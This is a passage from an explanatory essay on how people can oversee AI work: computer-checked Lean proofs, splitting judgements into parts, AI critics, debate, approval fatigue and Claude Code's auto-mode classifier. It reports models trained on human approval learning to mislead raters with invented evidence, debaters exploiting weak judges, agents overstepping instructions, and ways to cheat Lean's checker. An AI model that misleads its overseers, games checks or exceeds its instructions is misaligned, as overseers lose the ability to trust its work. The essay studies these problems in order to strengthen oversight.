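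According to Oxford University Press (2016), mathematicians' eyes also moved back and forth between lines more than students', particularly where the proof left a reason unstated. They were probably working out the missing reasons, which slows reading. Some of Weber's interviewees said they first skim a proof for its overall structure. In the eye-tracking study, however, half of the mathematicians' reading time had passed before they looked at the last line. *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) found no skimming of research papers either.

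Referees, the experts who check a paper before a journal publishes it, can miss errors when they already believe the result. Zeilberger (2026) describes a faulty step in one of his own published proofs, discovered when Google DeepMind translated the paper into a form a computer could check. The result was true, and the step was easy to fix. He suspects that the referees read the passage "just a bit too quickly while believing in the (correct) statement".

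Even determined readers may be unable to check all of a very long proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof combined about 300 pages of text with large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they could not certify all of it. An editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". Hales then led a project that finished checking the whole proof by computer in 2014.

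### What Lean checks

In formal verification, a small, trusted program checks that a proof establishes an exact statement. In Lean, a programming language for this purpose, users write definitions that fix the meaning of each term, a statement of the exact claim, and a proof that leads to the claim step by step. Lean's checker, called the kernel, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

The kernel checks every proof the same way, however elegant it is and whether a person or an AI wrote it. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore skip the proof, but they need to read the statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms the proof assumes.

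However, the kernel cannot detect a statement that differs from what its author meant. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that no refund is larger than the original payment. She uses Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and writes:

```
theorem refund_ok (paid refund : Nat) : paid - refund ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The first line states that the payment minus the refund is never negative. The second proves it from the fact that no natural number is below zero. The proof is correct, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 50 − 80 is 0 and the theorem holds even for a refund of €80 on a payment of €50. She should have written `refund ≤ paid`, which she could not prove without facts about how the program calculates refunds.

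A wrong hypothesis can do the same damage. If she means to cover payments between €10 and €1,000 but reverses both inequality signs, her theorem covers only payments that are at most €10 and also at least €1,000. No payment meets both conditions, so she could prove anything about such payments.

Both mistakes fit on one line, but a reader needs to know how Lean defines subtraction to spot the first. Short statements can be hard to judge. Kaufman and Murali's programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions they read, though most were very short. Testa (2026) is more optimistic in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*. He finds that AI-written definitions and statements are more likely to be wrong than human-written ones, but that people tend to notice quickly when one departs from its intended meaning.

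Readers don't always notice when a definition is wrong. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) found that his own paper misdescribed a definition on which all the later results depended. The referee had apparently missed it, and so had a critic, possibly using AI, who wrote to point out a subtler error in a lemma that the paper didn't need. Formal verification greatly reduces the amount of reading, but the part that remains needs a reader who knows the subject.

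### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Careful human reading worked well for the original proof. As Anthropic recounts, Andrew Wiles presented it in 1993, and two months into an intensive check, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to close it.

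In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents produced about 13 million lines, including 29,511 theorems that lead up to the final one.

The agents usually checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and they made mistakes. One agent argued that a false lemma was true and approved it, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case. Errors like this waste time but can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel would reject any proof of a false lemma. A badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof can't weaken the final theorem either, because the theorem's statement depends only on whole numbers,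 addition and powers as defined in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean.

Anthropic's team checked the statement by deriving Mathlib's own version of the theorem from the agents' version. A separate tool confirmed that the statement matched a reference file and ran the whole proof through the kernel again. A second kernel, written independently, also accepted the proof.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a separate project to formalise the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. He also asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned. At the 12 lines a minute that Baum and colleagues' reviewers managed, reading those lines would take less than ten minutes, while reading all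 13 million would take one person almost 12 years of full-time work.

Buzzard was looking for cheating, and Testa lists several ways an AI might exploit Lean, such as bypassing the kernel or quietly adding an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates the danger with a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a text function that gave one result by its logical definition and another when compiled. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms showed that the proof also relied on the compiler. Anthropic's build would have rejected the proof, because the build fails if the theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

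Buzzard's inspection is weaker evidence on its own, because he relied on an agent to pick out the suspicious lines. Together with the two kernels and the axiom check, it makes a hidden trick very unlikely.

### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Each of them belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of this classification theorem in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

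Buzzard wrote in a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was so long that it would be hopeless to have people formalise it. One part, the theorem that every finite group of odd order is solvable, had taken Georges Gonthier's team six years to formalise, according to Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had formalised the entire classification in 24 days.

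| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Time to formalise | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |
| Time for one person to read the Lean code | 12 years | 39 years |

(Reading times assume 12 lines a minute, seven hours a day and 220 days a year.)

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. If they had divided the code equally, each would have needed about 1,900 hours to read a share, but 24 days contain only 576 hours. They must have relied on Lean's kernel to check most of the code.

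The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published proof, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). But 34 departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages, were noteworthy. The most serious concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains that a key claim in Walter's 1986 proof fails for a group called PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) notes that the theorem is still true. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on another proof, which needed a new theorem.

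The faulty argument had apparently stood for 40 years. Mathematicians accepted the classification partly through trust and consensus, and *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker's history of the proof, discusses the role of both. Experts overlooked this error long before smartphones or AI assistants, which fits the view that people's capacity for checking was always limited.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, because a reader has to know that Lean's definitions of the 18 families and 26 sporadic groups are right. If a definition left out a simple group, the theorem would be false and Lean's kernel would reject every attempt to prove it. A definition that is too broad is more dangerous. If someone defined one family so loosely that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial to prove but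 would not establish the classification.

People can write and test such definitions separately from the proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the theorem in Lean seven years before Axiom's announcement, with placeholders for missing proofs. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) defines eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves that they have the right sizes and are simple. A definition that passes both checks is unlikely to be wrong by accident. But unless Axiom used the same definitions, someone would have to prove that the two sets agree before these checks could apply to Axiom's.

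For both theorems, a computer check replaced nearly all the reading that people would otherwise need to do to trust the result. The claim that no design can replace long, careful reading is therefore false for proofs like these.

### Checked but not understood

A computer-checked proof doesn't help anyone understand why the theorem is true. The check can still be useful to a mathematician who understands a theorem but isn't certain of it. Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of what he thought might be his most important theorem, writing, "Better be sure it's correct…" (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

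The gap matters more as AI produces more mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, far more than mathematicians could read closely in a few weeks. A month earlier, Buzzard had told Anthropic that checking AI-generated mathematics was usually an extremely costly, human-led process, and that automatic formalisation would make rigorous checks possible. But he wrote that the Fermat formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct. His own project includes a document that will let people explore a modern proof of the theorem, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one.

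The agents' Fermat code is a poor substitute for such a document. It has no comments, many of its names are machine-generated, and according to its documentation it "has not been refereed as mathematics". Some intermediate results have the names of famous theorems but cover only the special cases used in the proof, so someone who relied on the names could think the agents had proved much more than they did.

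People therefore remain the bottleneck wherever a community wants to understand and reuse the work. Mathlib had around 3,000 proposed changes open in September, with more than 600 active in the review queue, and its maintainers do not accept reviews by AI. They also expect contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can follow, though it thinks formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up with AI-generated mathematics.

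Zeilberger is more hopeful about what people can learn from computer checks. He expects mathematicians to think more sharply once they can easily get such careful reports on their papers. Links between code and text may also help. In Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, every piece of Lean code refers back to the matching passage of a 7,500-page reference work that mathematicians already use. Such links work only where people have already written the explanation, which they may not have done for a new result by an AI.

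### Software and questions without an exact statement

The method also works for some software, because a program is an exact text and a claim about its behaviour can be stated as a theorem. The security firm zkSecurity reports that one person formalised the mathematics of a cryptographic protocol in about six weeks of part-time work. One AI system stated conjectures and another tried to prove them, sometimes finding a counterexample instead.

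For the refund program, the engineer could write a statement that each refund request leads to at most one payment, however late the bank replies. A proof would cover every possible delay. The automated tests cover only the delays someone thought to include, so passing them is much weaker evidence. No valid proof could exist while the code contained the double-refund defect. With a proof checked by computer, she could verify this one property by reading a short statement and its definitions instead of 1,400 lines of code.

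She would still have to get those definitions right. If the program gives each retry a new request number, and her statement allows one payment per number, the theorem would be true but customers would still receive two refunds. The proof also depends on her description of the bank. If she assumes that a late reply means the payment has failed, the kernel cannot detect that real banks behave differently.

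Much of what overseers judge has no exact statement. A doctor who reads an AI's message to a patient wants it to be clear and not needlessly alarming. A computer could check that the message is under 200 words, but a short message can still frighten someone for no reason. Similarly, software can stop an agent from submitting forms to outside websites, but no one has an exact definition of acting in good faith. People still have to make such judgements, though they may be able to split them into smaller ones.

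## Splitting a long judgement into short ones: from book summaries to debate

Task decomposition means splitting one long judgement into short ones that a person can make separately. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried it on novels. To train a language model to summarise whole books, they needed people to rate its summaries. A rater would normally have to read the book first, which took over 12 hours on average.

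### Rating a summary without reading the book

The researchers' software cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage. It then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until only one was left. At every step, a person could compare the new summary with the short text behind it. A book of 100,000 words gives a tree like this:

| Level | Summaries | Text behind each summary |
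|---|---|---|
| Whole book | 1 | 3 summaries, up to 860 words |
| Large sections | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries, up to 1,010 words |
| Groups of passages | 19 | about 12 summaries, up to 1,150 words |
| Passages | 222 | 450 words of the book |

(Calculated from the lengths that Wu and colleagues aimed for, at 0.75 words per token.)

Someone who rated the top summary read at most 860 words of lower summaries and about 290 words of the summary itself, which together equal a little over 1% of the book's length. Raters also saw some earlier summaries for context, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so no single task involved much more than 1,500 words.

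The tree doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. Rating a passage took about four minutes, 2.5 to read it and 1.5 to compare two summaries. For all 222 passages, that comes to almost 15 hours, longer than it takes to read the book. Many people could share those hours, so none would have to concentrate for long. But the researchers saved time mainly because people rated only a sample of the steps, and the model learned from those ratings how to do the rest. This kind of decomposition therefore suits training better than checking one book, where the fault may be in a step that nobody rated.

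For the final test, two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than people's. They mixed up characters, focused more on early chapters and sometimes missed the point of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

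Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single step. Errors accumulated because raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model, given only that passage, described a marriage proposal. A rater one level up would be right to approve a new summary that repeated this error, because the proposal appears in the summary below. Omissions also add up. If each summary keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the detail survives all four levels only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

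Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to go back to the book when the summaries were confusing, but the models of 2021 could not take in enough text for that. Current models can read a whole novel at once, though people still need 12 hours to read one.

### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Decomposition assumes that the whole is sound if each part is:

whole is sound = part 1 is sound and part 2 is sound and … and part n is sound

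This is true of a spelling check, because no word in chapter 1 can cause a misspelling in chapter 9. It is false when a fault lies in the relation between parts. Suppose that two reviewers each receive one file of the engineer's refund code:

- File A: if the bank has not replied within 30 seconds, mark the refund as failed.
- File B: send every failed refund again.

Both rules are sensible, and each reviewer is right to approve their file. But if the bank pays the refund and takes 40 seconds to reply, the customer receives the money twice.

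A person at the next level up might also miss the fault. "Handles slow replies" and "retries failed refunds" are accurate summaries of the two files, but neither reveals it. To keep the detail that matters, whoever summarised file A would need to know what file B does with a failed refund. Wu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with mystery novels, where an early detail may become important only near the end.

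Reviewers could also judge pairs of parts, but n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The engineer's 23 files form 253 pairs, and the book's 222 passages form 24,531. Some faults also involve three or more parts. This may be one reason reviewers in the 2018 code-review experiment found no more defects when they received a large change in smaller parts. Formal verification avoids the problem because the kernel also checks how the parts of a proof fit together.

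Where no exact check exists, AI reviewers are not yet a reliable substitute. In a test described in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI review systems struggled to find contradictions planted in scientific papers. People rated 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences. The systems therefore struggled even though some of the planted errors were probably easier to spot than real ones.

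### AI critics

Another approach leaves the text whole and directs the reader to possible errors. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people then looked for flaws, either alone or with eight comments from an AI critic. The original texts were about 1,500 to 2,900 words long. With the critic, people found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it, and took only slightly longer.

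The critic also led people to make more invalid objections. The writers of the flawed summaries judged 71% of objections made with the critic's help valid and 73% of those made without it, but people with help made more objections. By a rough calculation, valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find bugs. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. The researchers think the main reason was that the reviewers made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of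 the bugs.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. People who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. The researchers could also make CriticGPT write longer reviews, which caught more bugs but included more false ones. In signal detection terms, this mostly changes the criterion, which is the threshold for reporting a bug.

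CriticGPT then reviewed ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who checked agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critic, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a convincing but false criticism may have influenced some raters. But a tool that flags answers for a second look is useful even if people reject three in four of its warnings, provided they can do so quickly.

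The main limitation for the engineer is that the code in this study was short. McAleese and colleagues did not study changes to several files or bugs spread across many lines, and those are where she most needs help.

More recent studies also suggest that critics help, though the evidence is limited. In *ExCritique* (2026), people doing a short, timed task found more faulty AI explanations with a visual critiquing tool than with a simpler tool. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, an AI conference. Survey respondents valued the reviews for finding technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but complained that some reviews misread the papers. These opinions don't show how often either happened.

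People also have to notice when the AI reviewer is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. These rates give a d′ of about 1.13 and a criterion of about 0.72, so the experts had some ability to tell correct assessments from incorrect ones but leaned strongly towards accepting the AI's assessments.

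### Debate about a text the judge cannot read

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or another AI decides which is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. A typical story had 7,000 tokens, or about 5,250 words, and the judges had to decide without reading it, although the debaters could.

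The debaters argued for three rounds in at most 900 words total, about a sixth of the length of the story. They could quote the story, and software marked quotes as verified if they matched the text. The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge doesn't know whether that answer is right.

| What people had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% |
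| Consultancy | 78% |
| Debate | 88% |
| The whole story (readers in an earlier study) | 89% |

The judges did almost as well with a debate as the earlier readers had with the whole story, although Khan and colleagues think 89% understates what readers could achieve on these questions. The judges' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy, unlike that of the programmers who missed silent defects. Keeping only judgements made with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges had answered 94% of those correctly.

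Debate could also help with faults that show up only when distant parts of a text are compared, because a debater who has read everything can quote the passages together and explain why they conflict. This depends on the debater's skill. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the AI defending the right answer had argued weakly, usually with poorly chosen quotes.

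For questions like these, debate is good evidence that some designs can replace long reading. But it saved less time than the length of the transcripts suggests. The project's 6,476 human judgements took over 1,000 hours, or more than nine minutes each on average, while reading a story would take about 22 minutes at 240 words a minute. The result also depends on verified quotes. Without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to check.

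Later experiments with people found smaller benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong beliefs. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy did not improve it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false belief about their topic. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

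The gain is weaker evidence than it seems. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, 53 of whom were right after the debate. By tossing coins, 92 judges would do at least that well about one time in 11. The debate group also started well below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points if everyone had ended up guessing. The consultancy group could not have gained as much from guessing.

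Combining several judges looks more promising. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate brought no further gain. If this holds up, several people who each read a short debate and vote separately may do better than one person, though an organisation would have to pay all of them.

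Debate may also stop working as AI systems become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues that compared four forms of oversight. At a given gap in ability between overseer and overseen, debate succeeded most often, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

### Raters with three minutes

Many AI models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training then rewards outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people.

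In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. The researchers compared judgements of outputs from before and after the models were trained. They trained one version of the question-answering model on judgements of similar answers and another on general ratings of chatbot replies.

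| Task | Time limit | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of similar answers | 3 min | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general ratings | 3 min | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 min | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The wrong programs became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a rater had written, though one of them passed only 26.8% of the full set.

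The raters didn't become lazier after the model was trained. They still used the whole three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). But the average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words. At 240 words a minute, even a reader with perfect concentration could read only 720 words in three minutes, less than a fifth of the passage.

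The time limit can't by itself explain why raters did worse after training, because the limit was the same before training. But no group had more time, so the study doesn't show how much a longer limit would have helped them.

Khan and colleagues took their questions from the same collection, QuALITY. Their judges never saw the story but were right 88% of the time after a debate. Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage but little time to read it, and they saw only one side of the argument. After the model's training, they were right 41.5% or 51.8% of the time, no better than guessing. The comparison is loose because the models, judges and exact questions differed, but it suggests that a good opposing argument can help a judge more than a long text they have no time to read.

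The models in this experiment were small, and the training used automatic checks in place of the raters. For programs, the check was whether the code passed the two easiest tests. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the problem came from training on a weak check.

Critics and debaters could learn to mislead people in the same way if training rewards them for being convincing. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by planting bugs, so the people rating the critic's comments knew of at least one real fault it should have found. For debate, Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 with different results. In one, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit it. In the other, training through debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high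 score without doing what its designers wanted.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared nine kinds of AI help for people who check facts. Raters judged single sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models, so the long judgement was already split into short ones. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences the AI was least sure of, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Using the raters' votes for those 280 sentences, 15% of the total, and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

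The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. Accuracy rose significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%, only when raters saw the search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with votes from raters who had this help.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right (86%) but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A short debate, with one argument on each side, made no difference in either case, possibly because raters ignored it.

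An equivalent tool for the refund code would show the two rules side by side, without a verdict on whether the code is safe. The engineer would no longer have to find the rules among 1,400 lines, but she would still have to work out what happens when the bank replies after 40 seconds. This might work well, but Jain and colleagues tested single sentences, and finding the right two rules is much harder than finding a web page about a factual claim.

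The best kind of help also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and raters who saw all of the AI's work, including its verdict and confidence, did worse than raters with no help.

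## Approval prompts and the loss of skill through using AI

Splitting a long judgement into short ones also gives people more judgements to make. Coding agents that ask permission before they act are an extreme case. Until recently, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Each request was short, but a developer could get dozens or hundreds a day.

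### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and a perfect overseer would approve those too. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But a plan contains more to disagree with than other requests do, and a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design.

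About 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic also measured attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

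The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since teams that let Claude run without approval requests produce about 25% more code changes. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached 50 requests, because people who click quickly get there sooner. Even so, these problems are unlikely to fully explain a figure as low as 13.6%.

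Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless requests. If they rejected 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests of any kind, they would have been poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones (d′ of about 0.78) and very reluctant to say no (criterion of about 1.49). Fading stamina for long texts can't explain this, because each request was short. The testers were more like baggage screeners who have seen fifty harmless bags in a row.

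### An automatic approver

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. According to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. Like Meta's RADAR, auto mode sorts actions by risk. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no approval. Riskier actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

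In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, nearly all of them harmless. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. Users can judge their own consent better because they know what they meant.

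Auto mode blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), far more than the testers did. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. When the danger is obvious, a person clicking through requests therefore adds almost nothing to the classifier's protection.

A careful reader might add much more. Anthropic wrote at launch that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which applies to the engineer with the refund code.

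### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users seem to oversee the agent differently from beginners. Anthropic studied this in February 2026, before auto mode existed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, CFA UK's copy of the study's summary, reports that new users let Claude run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeded 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. These users also interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

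Anthropic's interpretation is that people stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. This is plausible, but someone who is asked to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less reason to interrupt it. Some of the change may also have little to do with oversight. Claude Code required manual approval by default. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another copy of the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that users may just have adjusted the settings to their taste as they got to know the product. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as not intervening much more often, which is fair for a rise of four percentage points.

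These figures do not measure how many faults either group missed. The new style of oversight also requires a different kind of attention. In the longest sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. To intervene at the right moment, a person has to watch for all that time, and Mackworth's observers missed more and more signals when they had to keep watch like this. A person who does not watch has to come back later and read what happened.

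### Bainbridge's irony and the feedback loop

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators' skills and awareness of the situation fade, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. Auto mode could have this effect. It resumes asking for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The developer then has to judge an unusually difficult situation without having followed the routine work that led to it.

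Mitchell and colleagues apply the irony to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The problems they describe last for very different lengths of time. Tiredness passes with rest, and a developer who has lost track of an agent can catch up by reading its log, but a lost skill comes back only with practice, if at all. Loss of skill is therefore the problem that would make human oversight worse from year to year.

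They also describe a feedback loop through training. Developers often evaluate agents partly by how users respond, and may train them on those responses. A tired overseer approves more faulty work, especially if it comes with a fluent explanation. If the developer counts each approval as a success, the agent learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next overseer less careful.

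Suppose that an alert overseer approves 95% of sound work and 20% of faulty work. Doing sound work then raises the agent's chance of approval by 75 percentage points. If a tired overseer approves 97% of sound work and 86% of faulty work, which are about the rates in Anthropic's data, doing sound work raises that chance by only 11 points. If a confident summary also raises the tired overseer's approval of faulty work to 98%, the agent is more likely to get approval for faulty work with a confident summary than for sound work with a plain one.

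Evidence supports separate parts of this loop. The testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. In Wen and colleagues' experiments on raters with little time, training on human approval made models more convincing but no more accurate. But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and give no example of a product in which the whole loop has occurred. A company can break the loop by training on checked results instead of approvals.

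### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also cite developers' own reports of fading attention and a study of brain activity, and argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. The difference between searching and authorising is real, but the rest of the reply is weaker. Developers' reports can show that the work is tiring without showing that anyone has lost a skill. Fast progress is a reason to doubt that people will adapt in time, but it doesn't show how large the effects are. Finding that out requires measuring the same skill with and without AI use.

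Another objection is that tools with better explanations and fuller logs will solve this problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they answer that explanations rely on the abilities that AI use may weaken and can create unwarranted trust, and that no interface can cure tiredness after a long session. The studies of web agents support them, since a better display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors. But their reply applies only to tools that help a person judge. Lean's kernel and Anthropic's classifier do the checking themselves, and the classifier blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. With tools like these, a decline in the overseer's abilities matters less, though people still have to decide what the tool should check.

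The last objection is that better-aligned AI systems will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that the law requires oversight now, and that training on the preferences of tired raters could make alignment worse. This response is convincing against the claim that oversight is already obsolete, but less so against the more modest claim that agents will make fewer mistakes. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and people miss 20% of them, so 0.2% of all actions cause harm. If only 0.01% of a better agent's actions are harmful, and its bored overseers miss 90% of those, harm falls to 0.009%. People are then about 22 times safer despite the worse oversight, provided that the remaining mistakes are no more serious than before. However, someone still has to find the rare harmful actions to know that the rate is that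 low.

### Do experts lose skill?

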